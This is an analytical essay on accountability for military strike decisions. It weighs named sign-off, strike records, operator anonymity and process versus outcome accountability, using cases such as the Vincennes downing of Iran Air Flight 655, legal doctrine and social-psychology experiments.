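The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one morally responsible. Thompson thought both usual solutions distort responsibility. One is to hold the person at the top responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences,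 and that the search for anyone else responsible then often stops. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which makes every member equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

Thompson's test is whether a person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Averill helped to cause the deaths and nobody forced Averill to give approval, but Averill did not know who was in the building. This ignorance is only a partial excuse. Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, and out-of-date target data is surely one. The analyst and the keepers of the database are also partly responsible. Even if investigators blame each person fairly, the harm may be greater than the sum of their faults.

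A named sign-off does not solve this problem and may hide it, because an investigator who starts from the approval entry already has a suspect.

### The moral crumple zone

Automation makes it even easier to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of a complex system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

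In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom wrongly pulled the nose up. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

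Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating because the rules themselves push blame towards the human, though she does not claim that the pilots made no mistakes. Regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. A targeting program whose every recommendation needs an officer's approval could be protected from blame in the same way.

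Of Elish's cases, the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is the most relevant to log design, because it involved a recording. A car running Uber's self-driving software hit a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver looking down just before the impact. After the footage came out, news coverage soon focused on the driver, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, a decision that no camera had recorded.

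Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the public heard about the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, and that the technicians had almost no way to know anything was wrong. People are more likely to blame the operator when an accident is reported immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it. A strike that kills children can be in the news within hours, and the officer who approved it always seems to have had that chance. Elish's cases are all civilian, though, and Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame.

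An officer who expects to be blamed for other people's errors has a particularly good reason to write a defensive log. Better training would not remove that reason, because the officer would be right about the risk.

### Bad design or the usual design

Supporters of named sign-off can reply that these are problems with badly designed accountability. Averill goes along with the general because the general asks the questions, and becomes defensive because the questions come after the decision. An outside reviewer who samples approvals at random and asks what the officer checked would remove much of the incentive to do either. Thompson, too, wants investigators to find out who did what, mainly so that someone can redesign the jobs. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not blaming individuals, because its report then could not show which posts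 needed to change. On this approach, the record should name both Averill and an officer whose job is to keep the target data current.

Decent evidence supports the reply. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments, far more than the handful that both sides usually cite. The Accountable Governance research project describes one experiment in which professional regulators worked through conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can improve regulators' recall of the evidence and stop them from overweighting what they read last.

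*Coping with uncertainty* (2025) goes further by testing what makes people defensive. In the study, 315 managers in a large organisation responded to invented scenarios. They made more defensive decisions when the scenario had both a leader who lacked authenticity and a team that lacked psychological safety, meaning that its members feared embarrassment or punishment if they admitted a mistake. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team. This is causal evidence that defensiveness depends on the working environment, though a manager reading a scenario has much less to fear than an officer after a fatal strike.

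Critics reply with an argument that rests more on how armed forces work than on any experiment. An armed force is a hierarchy, so the person who reads Averill's log may also decide on Averill's next posting. Secrecy keeps most outsiders from seeing the file. Inquiries tend to follow civilian deaths and bad publicity, when the result is already known and the institution has its own reputation to protect. A force could arrange things differently, but commanders have reasons not to, because they would have to give outsiders access to their decisions and use scarce staff time to review strikes that nobody has complained about.

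### Telling the two apart

Researchers could test whether records make officers protect themselves by comparing what officers privately think with what they sign. This would be more useful than measuring the length of logs, since careful and frightened officers both write more. They could give experienced officers the same set of exercise targets and ask each of them, in confidence, what the best decision would be. One group would then approve or refuse the targets anonymously. A second would do so by name, expecting questions from their own commander if a strike went wrong. A third would also sign, but would expect an outside reviewer to pick cases at random.

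The targets would need to include some bad ones with tidy files and some sound ones with untidy files. If signing itself makes people defensive, the gap between private judgment and signed decision should widen in both named groups, and both should approve the bad targets with tidy files. If the problem is the design of the sign-off system, only the officers answering to their own commander should show these effects, and those expecting the outside reviewer should catch more of the planted errors than the anonymous officers do.

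The rejoinder about armed forces needs evidence from real ones. An observer could count how many logged strikes are reviewed when no one has complained, and record who reviews them. After a force introduces named sign-off, critics would expect more entries recording that a lawyer concurred and fewer typed doubts, with no increase in requests for fresh imagery. Supporters would expect more of these requests, and expect officers to call off more strikes for reasons that later prove sound. To check for misplaced blame, an observer could examine what investigators recommend after a bad strike, especially whether their recommendations ever extend beyond the approving officer to whoever kept the map.

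## The case that records are owed to the law and to victims

Many lawyers would want Colonel Averill's approval on file even if someone proved that signing for a strike makes no difference to how officers think, because they are concerned with what happens after the strike. If it killed two children in the building beside the truck, their parents could document the deaths and damage, but they could not find out that the label "storage" rested on a fourteen-month-old image, or that an analyst had asked about two small figures at the door. That evidence exists only on the attacker's computers. If the attacker kept none of it, nobody could tell whether the deaths resulted from an honest mistake, carelessness or murder.

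### What the law requires

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extended the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but much of what follows also binds states as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as law.

Article 57, on precautions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, and to take all feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. The article doesn't mention records. But as West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, the lawfulness of an attack depends on the information available when the weapon was launched, not on later discoveries. To judge Averill fairly, an investigator would have to know what Averill could have known at 14:32, and people are unlikely to remember that accurately after learning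 that children have died.

The word "feasible" also creates a need for evidence. During drafting of the article, Britain and some other states took the word to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including those that affect the success of the operation. The treaty commentary calls that reading too broad, since it could put the mission ahead of civilians. Averill's stated reason was that the launcher would probably move before dark. It was only 14:32, so an investigator might ask why nobody used the afternoon to get a new picture of the building.

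*Command responsibility and failure to act*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by the people under them and, where necessary, to suppress breaches and report them to the competent authorities. The ICRC counts anyone responsible for subordinates' conduct as a commander, down to a non-commissioned officer with a few soldiers, so the duty applies to many people in a strike cell besides the colonel.

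Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, superiors are not absolved if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. A prosecutor therefore has to show what information reached the superior and when, and without messages or logs, the best witness to that is the defendant.

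Commanders must also investigate suspected war crimes, and West notes that failing to do so is itself a violation of international law. The standards for an adequate investigation are much less settled. A presentation of the *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), which the Geneva Academy drew up with the ICRC, lists "implicit obligations" and a lack of detailed standards among the problems with the existing law.

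None of these rules expressly requires a force to keep a written record of a strike. Article 87 comes closest, but it requires a report only about a breach and doesn't specify its form. The duties to take precautions and to investigate imply a record, because compliance seems hard to check without one. Command responsibility doesn't require a record, but it is difficult to enforce without one. A force that keeps almost no records may therefore not breach any express rule until someone asks it to investigate.

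Legal claims also do not always require a named individual. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a conflict, even when they exceed their orders, and it owes reparations for unlawful harm. A family seeking compensation from a state could in principle rely on an audit log that contained only account numbers, whereas prosecutors need to identify a person.

### Why memory is not enough

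In 1988 American investigators asked the people involved what had happened, and they had a recording to compare with the answers.

On 3 July that year, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship reported that it had engaged an F-14 fighter that had ignored warnings and was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

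The ship's combat system, Aegis, stored its radar data and many of its operators' button presses on magnetic tape. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used the tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the airliner had climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was flying at about 380 knots inside a civilian air corridor, and the only identification code the system held for it was the one the control tower had assigned.

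The crew don't seem to have been lying. Several remembered the aircraft descending. One recalled a height of 7,800 feet at ten miles, a number "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." According to the tapes, the airliner climbed past that height about three minutes before the launch and did not return to it until it was falling out of the sky. The operator who kept announcing the descent, yelling towards the end, had a display in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing.

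The testimony and the tapes differed so much that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. The investigation's reviewers found the most reasonable explanation to be stress combined with "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are certain of an attack misread whatever doesn't fit it. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vincennes incident*, explores another possibility, that the crew mixed up two aircraft. Early in the flight, the ships' shared data network had dropped the airliner's first track number, 4474, and kept another. The old number then appeared on an aircraft about 110 miles away. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, roughly two minutes before the launch, and that the aircraft carrying it was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the ship reported for Flight 655. The match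 may be a coincidence, but nobody could have found it from the crew's memories alone.

The tapes also had gaps. Analysts could not recover the console actions of Captain Will Rogers, who gave the order to fire, or of two of the senior officers advising him. They could tell to the second when Rogers turned the firing key, but not what he had looked at. The most important doubt anyone raised was not on the tapes, and investigators know of it from testimony. About three minutes before the launch, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

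The senior officers who reviewed the findings also disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information had been decisive. Both accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he was told, and the investigation found no culpable conduct. People still had to judge whether Rogers should have fired, even though the tapes could establish where the airliner was.

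Records can also clear people. The record counts against the crew's account of the flight, but it also counts against Iran's accusation that the United States shot the airliner down deliberately. The investigation rejected that accusation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Some of the better evidence against it is a radio warning that the ship addressed to an "Iranian F-14" about two minutes before the launch, when the crew had no reason yet to prepare an excuse.

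### What the families are owed

*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, by the University of Exeter ethicist Reed, starts from the moral claim that people may demand a reckoning for any killing, and that other people must give it. LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Reed finds versions of this demand for a reckoning in many religions and cultures. In the Genesis passage that requires a reckoning for bloodshed, the Hebrew verb means to enquire or to seek with care. On this view, a payment without an explanation would provide only part of what is owed.

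The United States apologised for Flight 655 and offered the families compensation. The findings also corrected the worst of the first account of the pilot's actions. In the weeks after the shootdown, American officials had described an aircraft flying unusually fast at low altitude and angling down towards the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*. The pilot's family would have read that he had flown at a warship like an attacker. The tapes showed a routine climb. Crowe still blamed the airliner for failing to monitor the distress frequency, so the findings did not clear the pilot entirely.

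This part of the argument depends least on how records affect officers. Even if Averill's log made Averill no more careful and no court ever convicted anyone, the parents would have a claim to know why their children died. It is less clear that they have a legal right to read the file. The law of war requires states and commanders to investigate, but none of the articles above gives a family access to the results.

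The parents may not need Averill's name. An account of the old image, the three minutes of watching and the decision not to wait might answer most of their questions. But "somebody approved it" is a strange thing to tell a parent, and Reed's reckoning is between people, so an anonymous account may never feel complete.

### Records for weapons that choose their own targets

The captain of the Vincennes could explain his decision. If a weapon selects its own target, there may be no one to ask about the final choice, and several writers think more of the explanation has to come from the record.

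*Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, by the international lawyer Khachatryan, makes the most direct case for attributable records. Khachatryan wants legal, technical and operational authorities to sign a recurring legal review of every military AI system. The system's logs and metadata would link each stage of its life, from data collection to review after use, to identifiable people or teams. Each attack should also have an understandable record of the information the system used, the options rejected, and how the military advantage was weighed against harm to civilians. Khachatryan presents tamper-resistant records as part of taking effective precautions. That goes well beyond the wording of Article 57, but it is a reasonable view of what the article needs to work.

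Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls for compulsory logging or interpretable models so that courts can decide whether harm was foreseeable and who caused it. Mako thinks there is an accountability gap because criminal law requires a guilty mind, and the only people to prosecute may be programmers who could not have predicted the failure and commanders who did not choose the target.

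West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, thinks people exaggerate this gap. Many people help to build and use any weapon, and tragedies without a culprit happened long before AI. A commander who sends out a system without reasonably understanding it is liable for a resulting war crime. If software fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, no individual is guilty, but the state remains responsible because it accepted the risk by deploying the system.

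West calls for reviews after each action, target recommendations that people can interpret, and procedures to report and investigate violations, but does not propose signed logs. Still, West's position depends on records at least as much as Mako's does. To apply it, an investigator has to establish what the commander understood about the weapon, what use they authorised, and what they did once it went wrong. Without that evidence, no one might ever be held responsible, even if the law has no gap.

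Reed doubts that investigators will always be able to trace a killing to whoever committed it, partly because states apply the rules unevenly. All parties to Additional Protocol I must check whether new weapons would be lawful, yet Reed reports that most have no proper process for doing so. Reed therefore argues for "imputed accountability", which would attribute a violation to a person or institution that can be deemed culpable, even if they did not commit the act themselves. Rather than improve logs, this would provide a remedy when the person responsible cannot be traced. It would also give institutions less reason to keep poor records, since they could not escape accountability by being unable to say who did what. The danger, as Elish described, is that whoever is nearest gets the blame. Reed concedes that no international body is close to being able to impute accountability fairly.

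### When the state keeps the file closed

One objection is that victims will never see these records. Mako acknowledges that people who sue over wartime harm often face state immunity, and that even if a case goes ahead, the evidence they need may be classified. Reed points out that many states have self-interested reasons to avoid being governed at all. After the Minab strike, Central Command restricted access to investigators' interview findings even among its own officers.

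The Vincennes case offers some support for this objection too. The analysts sent their first results on 8 and 9 July, so the Navy probably knew within a week that the airliner had been climbing. The Pentagon did not publish its findings until 19 August, nearly seven weeks after the shootdown, although parts of them leaked earlier. The public had an incorrect account for most of that time, even though the government had the tapes.

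Proponents reply that a state can release a closed file later, under a new government or a court order, but only if someone made the record. Records are also useful inside the force. Fogarty's team used the tapes to separate the crew's failings from the equipment's, and found that the radar data had been accurate. Crowe nonetheless noticed that the large screens in front of the captain could not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recommended looking into adding this. Such a change could benefit future passengers whether or not any family read the report.

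Secrecy can also be legitimate. A censor blacked out part of the criteria that American ships used to classify an aircraft as commercial in the released version of the Vincennes investigation. An enemy who knew those criteria could presumably make an attacking aircraft meet them, which would endanger sailors and, before long, airline passengers. Strike records may likewise expose an informant or show an enemy what a drone's camera can't see.

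Supporters of disclosure can accept all this and ask for only part of the file. The 1988 report withholds intelligence details and most of the crew's names, and a reader can still follow the airliner's height and speed almost minute by minute. But the state under investigation chooses what to black out, and the families cannot check its choices. They would need someone outside the chain of command, cleared to read everything, to tell them whether a paragraph was removed to protect an informant or to spare a general embarrassment.

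## Whether operators should be known by name, and to whom

The Pentagon's findings on the Vincennes named Captain Rogers but not most of his crew. In March 1989, eight months after the ship shot down the airliner, a pipe bomb exploded in a van that Rogers's wife was driving in San Diego. She got out unhurt. Investigators never established who planted the bomb or whether it was connected to the shootdown, but officers who heard about it might understandably want to stay anonymous.

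A force that puts Colonel Averill's name on an approval still has to decide who may see the name. The people in the strike cell will know it whether or not it is on the form. The force can give the name to an investigator or a court and still withhold it from the press or the parents of the dead children.

### The case for hiding names

On 8 January 2025 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) ordered most of their troops to stop appearing in the media under their own names. According to JNS's *IDF troops ordered to hide face, name in media*, which quotes from the order, anyone below brigadier general and soldiers of any rank who hold a foreign nationality may appear only under a first initial and with a blurred face. Other officers may give their full names after a briefing from a military lawyer. Ynetnews' *IDF to conceal identities of combat troops amid global legal threats* puts the cut-off one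 rank higher. Israel had applied similar rules to pilots and special forces for decades.

The order followed a case in Brazil, where a judge told police to investigate an Israeli reservist on holiday over alleged war crimes in Gaza. He left the country in a hurry. The Hind Rajab Foundation, a pro-Palestinian group based in Belgium, had pushed for the investigation. In Arab News' *Israeli military tightens media rules over war crimes prosecution concern* (2025), an army spokesman accuses such groups of "connecting the dots" between pictures soldiers posted from Gaza and those they posted from holidays abroad. The new rules also forbid the media to link an interviewee to a specific combat event.

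The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation targets IDF soldiers worldwide with no prosecutions* reports that by August 2026 the foundation had filed complaints against at least 86 soldiers in at least 30 countries. Authorities took substantive action over 11 of them. Belgian authorities, for example, detained and questioned two soldiers at a music festival. No complaint had led to an indictment. The foundation has continued to file complaints, including one against two soldiers visiting Barcelona, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation files complaint against two IDF soldiers in Spain*.

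The lack of indictments is hard to interpret. Some of the accusations may be weak, but the soldier in Brazil left before police could act, so the evidence in his case was never tested. Soldiers can also suffer a good deal without an indictment, if they spend a night in custody or have to give up travelling. However, the foundation works mostly from social media footage and other open sources, so these cases show that being publicly identifiable carries a legal risk. They are much weaker evidence against keeping names in a confidential file, which the Israeli order does not stop the army from doing.

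American practice with drone crews is less consistent. When the US Air Force decorated five drone operators in 2018, it left their surnames out of the press release. A spokeswoman quoted in Task & Purpose's *Why did the Air Force withhold the names of 5 drone operators* called this a "practice", not an official policy, and cited the operators' security and the tactical details of their job. The War Zone's *USAF reveals details about some of its most secretive drone units* adds that the Air Force did not disclose who received which medal. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an Air National Guard commander banned last names in interviews with Reaper drone crews. He was worried about protests against drones and about events like the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas base, although the gunman there, who killed 13 people, was an Army officer and did not need published names to find his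 victims.

Time made fun of the Air Force for concealing the surnames of drone pilots and then printing them in the caption of a photograph that anyone could download. Two F-15E pilots who had crashed in Libya, by contrast, had gone on CNN under their full names. In 2025 Creech Air Force Base, in Nevada, published a Reaper pilot's full name, rank and squadron beside a picture of a flight over a training range. Perhaps the sensible worry is about tying a named person to a particular strike, which the Israeli ban on mentioning specific combat events also seems meant to prevent.

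### Whether anonymity loosens restraint

Opponents of secrecy fear that people may act cruelly when nobody can recognise them. Psychologists use the term deindividuation for a state in which people in a crowd or behind a mask lose their sense of being a separate person, and with it some of their usual restraint. Cruelty is a more serious concern than the reduced effort seen in Latané's shouting experiments.

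Watson tested the idea in 1973 with anthropologists' records of 23 societies. In 15 of them, warriors painted themselves, put on masks or otherwise changed their appearance before battle, and 12 of those 15 ranked among the most destructive in how they killed, tortured and mutilated enemies. Only one of the eight societies whose warriors did not change their appearance ranked among the most destructive. Silke (2003), in *Deindividuation, anonymity and violence*, studied 500 violent assaults in Northern Ireland, 206 of them by people in disguise. The disguised attackers caused more serious injuries, attacked more people at the scene, committed more vandalism and were more likely to threaten their victims afterwards.

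The gap in Watson's figures is too wide to be chance, but neither study can show that disguise caused the violence. Someone planning a severe beating has more reason to wear a mask because he has more to fear from being recognised. A society that fights to exterminate its neighbours may also have more elaborate rituals for going to war. And in a small society, a painted warrior's own side probably still knows who he is. Watson's warriors and Silke's attackers were hiding from enemies, victims or police. A drone pilot whose surname is left out of a press release is anonymous to strangers, but the pilot's commander has the name, the log and the video.

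Experiments can deal with some of these problems. In *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Beaman and colleagues assigned more than 1,300 children to different conditions and secretly watched whether they stole sweets and money. The children stole more when they were anonymous and more when they were in a group. Yet Diener's 1977 review, *Deindividuation*, concluded that the wider research had not confirmed that deindividuation causes antisocial behaviour.

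The best-known experiments on anonymity contradict each other, according to *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016). In the 1960s, Philip Zimbardo had women students give electric shocks to another person. Those in hoods and oversized coats gave longer shocks than those in normal clothes with name tags. When he repeated the experiment with soldiers, the identifiable ones gave longer shocks. In 1979, Johnson and Downing dressed people either as nurses or in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and those dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks. What the costume represented seems to have affected how people behaved.

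Postmes and Spears pooled 60 studies in 1998 and found little sign that anonymity in itself makes people break society's general rules. Anonymous people followed the norms of their immediate situation more closely. In a 2001 experiment, reported in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues nudged some groups towards efficiency and others towards helping people. Only the anonymous groups' solutions followed the nudge. The researchers favour the explanation that people who can't see each other as individuals think of themselves more as members of the group.

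Huang and Li combined 13 articles on the same effect online and found that it was small on average, at 0.16. It was 0.22 in studies where participants knew that a rival group existed and 0.10 where there was none. A strike cell always has a rival group, but I would not use these studies to estimate how much that matters, because the participants were mostly discussing things by computer and nobody was hurt.

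Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Disputing deindividuation* that the way to cure bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms rather than to single out individuals. On this view, hiding names could make a careful unit more careful but make a unit that celebrates body counts worse. Opponents of secrecy can reply that commanders change a unit's norms partly by finding out who broke them.

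### When nobody knows who fired

Some institutions prevent even the executioners from knowing whether they caused a death. In a Utah firing squad, five officers shoot together and one rifle holds a blank, so each officer can think there is a one in five chance that they killed nobody, though an experienced shooter may be able to tell from the recoil. In Japanese execution chambers, several officers press buttons at the same moment, and only one button opens the trapdoor. In South Carolina, by contrast, all three members of the firing squad fired live rounds when the state executed a prisoner in March 2025.

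The blank round in a firing squad makes some sense because the squad has nothing left to decide. A court has passed the sentence, officials have signed the papers under their own names, and nobody wants a shooter to reconsider the evidence. But a drone crew has to keep checking the target's identification until it releases the weapon. If its members half believe that someone else is doing the killing, they have less reason to speak up about two small figures at a door. Caspar's experiments suggest that people who give orders and people who follow them both feel less that they caused the result, so a strike cell may already have a weak, unplanned version of the blank round's effect.

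### A name under seal

A force can keep a record of an operator's name without making it public. The U.S. Code's *Personnel in overseas, sensitive, or routinely deployable units*, reproduced by PocketLaw, lets the Secretary of Defense withhold the identities of people in such units from the public, but does not let officials withhold them from Congress. It also treats rank and official title as identifying information, so the public may not learn whether a captain or a colonel approved a strike.

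A fuller scheme for Averill's strike might look like this.

| Reader | What they see | How they could learn more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike cell and commander | Full name | They already know it |
| Outside reviewer of sampled strikes | A service number, the same on every strike Averill approves | Written request, with reasons, to whoever keeps the register |
| Criminal investigator | Full name, once there is a credible suspicion of a crime | No further step |
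| Court | Full name | The judge decides whether the public hears it |
| Parents and press | Rank, role and a code used for this strike only | Application to a judge |

A permanent number for each officer lets a reviewer notice that one officer approved four of the last five strikes that killed children. But if the public had that number, anyone who linked it to Averill once could identify everything Averill had ever approved. A new code for each strike limits that exposure, though it also hides the pattern from outsiders.

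The rule for unsealing a name matters more than the codes. If Averill's general controls it, the general can shield a favourite and expose a troublesome officer. It would be safer to give control to a judge outside the chain of command, with a deadline for answering requests and a log of every request, including those refused. The judge could also give the parents part of what they want, such as the reason for the approval and what happened to the officer afterwards, and withhold the name if there is a real threat to Averill's family.

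The British inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when soldiers shot dead 13 civilians in Londonderry in 1972, similarly referred to most of the soldiers by letters. One of them, Soldier F, later stood trial for murder under that letter, and a judge acquitted him in October 2025. So a court can try someone whose name the public does not officially know. His anonymity was incomplete, however, because a member of Parliament had named him in 2021 in the House of Commons, where members are legally protected for what they say.

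Theft is a bigger danger. Militarnyi's *Data Leak at the Pentagon Affects Over 3 Million* (2026) reports that unauthorised users had access to unencrypted Pentagon personnel files from at least October 2025 until July 2026. Charles's *Leftist 'Hacktivist' Group Doxxes Over 40,000 Law Enforcement Employees* (2026) reports that in October activists leaked personal data on staff and contractors of the US Department of Homeland Security. A list of who approved which strike would attract more skilled thieves than either set of records. The force would do well to keep the register small and off the main network, and to encrypt each name separately so that decrypting one does not expose the rest.

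### Which audience matters

Peers and commanders know who Averill is under any of these arrangements, so hiding the name from the public should not remove whatever restraint those people provide. That restraint may be weak, because the norm research suggests that peers make a person more likely to do what the unit already approves of, and the general's known opinions can have the same effect.

An outside investigator seems most likely to have the effect that supporters of named sign-off want, because the investigator most closely resembles the stranger in Tetlock's experiments. The investigator has to be able to reach Averill and ask questions, but that doesn't require anyone else to know Averill's name. A court, however, needs a name to convict somebody, and the risk of conviction may discourage people from writing things down.

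The public is a poor audience by Lerner and Tetlock's standards. It hears about strikes that go wrong, usually after everyone knows the result, and a few of its members may send threats. Its one advantage is that it does not belong to the institution. If the unit, the general and the inspectors are all indifferent to civilian deaths, identifying Averill to them achieves nothing. That is a serious argument for publishing findings and for naming the senior officers who set the rules, as Israel's order still allows, but a less persuasive one for naming everyone who held a camera on a target.

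To test this, researchers could run a targeting exercise in which every officer's commander and colleagues know who decided what. A third of the officers would have their names kept internal, a third would have names that an outside reviewer could unseal, and a third would have their names and decisions given to a panel of journalists. Half of the units in each group would first train under instructors who praise speed, and half under instructors who praise calling off a doubtful strike. If anonymity loosens restraint by itself, officers whose names stay internal should approve more bad strikes in both kinds of unit. If Postmes and Spears are right, those officers should approve more bad strikes only in units trained for speed, and fewer than officers whose names go outside in units trained to hold back. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of a bomb in the family van, so it would probably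 understate the effect of publicity.

A ceasefire in Gaza began eleven days after the Israeli order, so a simple comparison of conduct before and after the order would be unreliable. A better comparison might use soldiers who had already appeared under their own names, since the army did not go back and blur them. When fighting resumed, some units would have contained both publicly named and unnamed soldiers of the same rank. Researchers would need the army's own files to compare how the two groups behaved, and they would have to allow for the possibility that soldiers who volunteer for television interviews were different to begin with.

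## Answering for the procedure or for the result

Anyone questioning Colonel Averill about the truck strike can ask how the colonel reached the decision, or who turned out to be behind the north door. People under process accountability expect others to judge only how they decided, while those under outcome accountability expect others to judge only what happened.

Supporters and critics of named sign-off often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different questions in mind. Supporters picture a reviewer who pulls a file at random and asks what the officer checked, while critics picture an inquiry into the deaths of two children. Trust probably matters too, because people disagree a good deal about how far to trust an army at war. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in political arguments people tend to demand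 results from those they distrust and to accept explanations of procedure from those they trust.

Accountability for procedure and accountability for results can both go wrong. Judging people by results rewards good luck and punishes bad luck, and people find ways to improve their numbers. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year. To make earnings rise on schedule, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, which lost the company money. A commander scored on correct identifications could refuse every doubtful target, and the score would not show the launchers that got away.

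Judging people by procedure can turn into a ritual in which they put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers also think it leaves dissenters unprotected. If colleagues dismiss an analyst's unpopular forecast as sloppy work, the analyst can get credit for being right only if results also count.

### What a court would judge

The law of war mostly judges how a decision was made. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through Finnmark, in northern Norway. He believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him, so he had the inhabitants removed and their homes destroyed to keep the Soviets from using them. The pursuit never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge. It found that the destruction had not been necessary, but acquitted him because it judged conditions "as they appeared to the defendant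 at the time", a standard lawyers call the Rendulic rule.

However, an honest belief is not always enough. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal judged Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded troops besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" test. Under it, Averill could not escape blame by never opening the target folder or by filling in every field on a form without considering the answers.

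By the same test, a careless approval may breach the duty to take precautions even if the strike happens to destroy a real launcher. But hardly anyone will investigate that approval, so in practice results largely determine whose process is examined. They may also affect who is disciplined after a real strike.

### Experiments with a right answer

In an early comparison, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people make judgments about other people's attitudes. They thought that telling people to answer for results does not help them achieve those results. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) summarise the two experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, and by their account the findings only partly supported this idea. People who had to explain their process were no more accurate overall. In one experiment their confidence matched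 their success more closely, and in the other they were better at telling true cases from false ones. They also made more use of irrelevant information, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did when predicting grades.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports a clearer advantage. Participants played marketing managers who predicted from pictures how popular phones would be with elderly people. The phones differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard, and participants learned the right answer after each prediction. Some knew that they would have to justify how they judged a phone and that evaluators would score only the argument, while others knew that evaluators would score only their accuracy.

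Across three studies, people who answered for their process predicted a phone's popularity better than people who answered for their results when each feature added a fixed amount to that popularity. They had no advantage when the effect of one feature depended on the others. De Langhe and colleagues think people solve the simple version by working out a rule, and that expecting to explain themselves helps them do it. In the complex version, they think people do better by remembering similar phones, and expecting to explain themselves does not help with that.

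Identifying a target often looks more like the complex version. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb, unless it is the season when farmers water their fields after dark. A rule that adds points for digging and for darkness will get the farmer killed.

Even the advantage in simple tasks may be smaller than it first seemed. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga (2021) repeated the simple phone task with students from the same university's pool, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. The advantage was about half as large, and the data were compatible with no advantage at all. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment had found a benefit in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but Sluga found no real difference.

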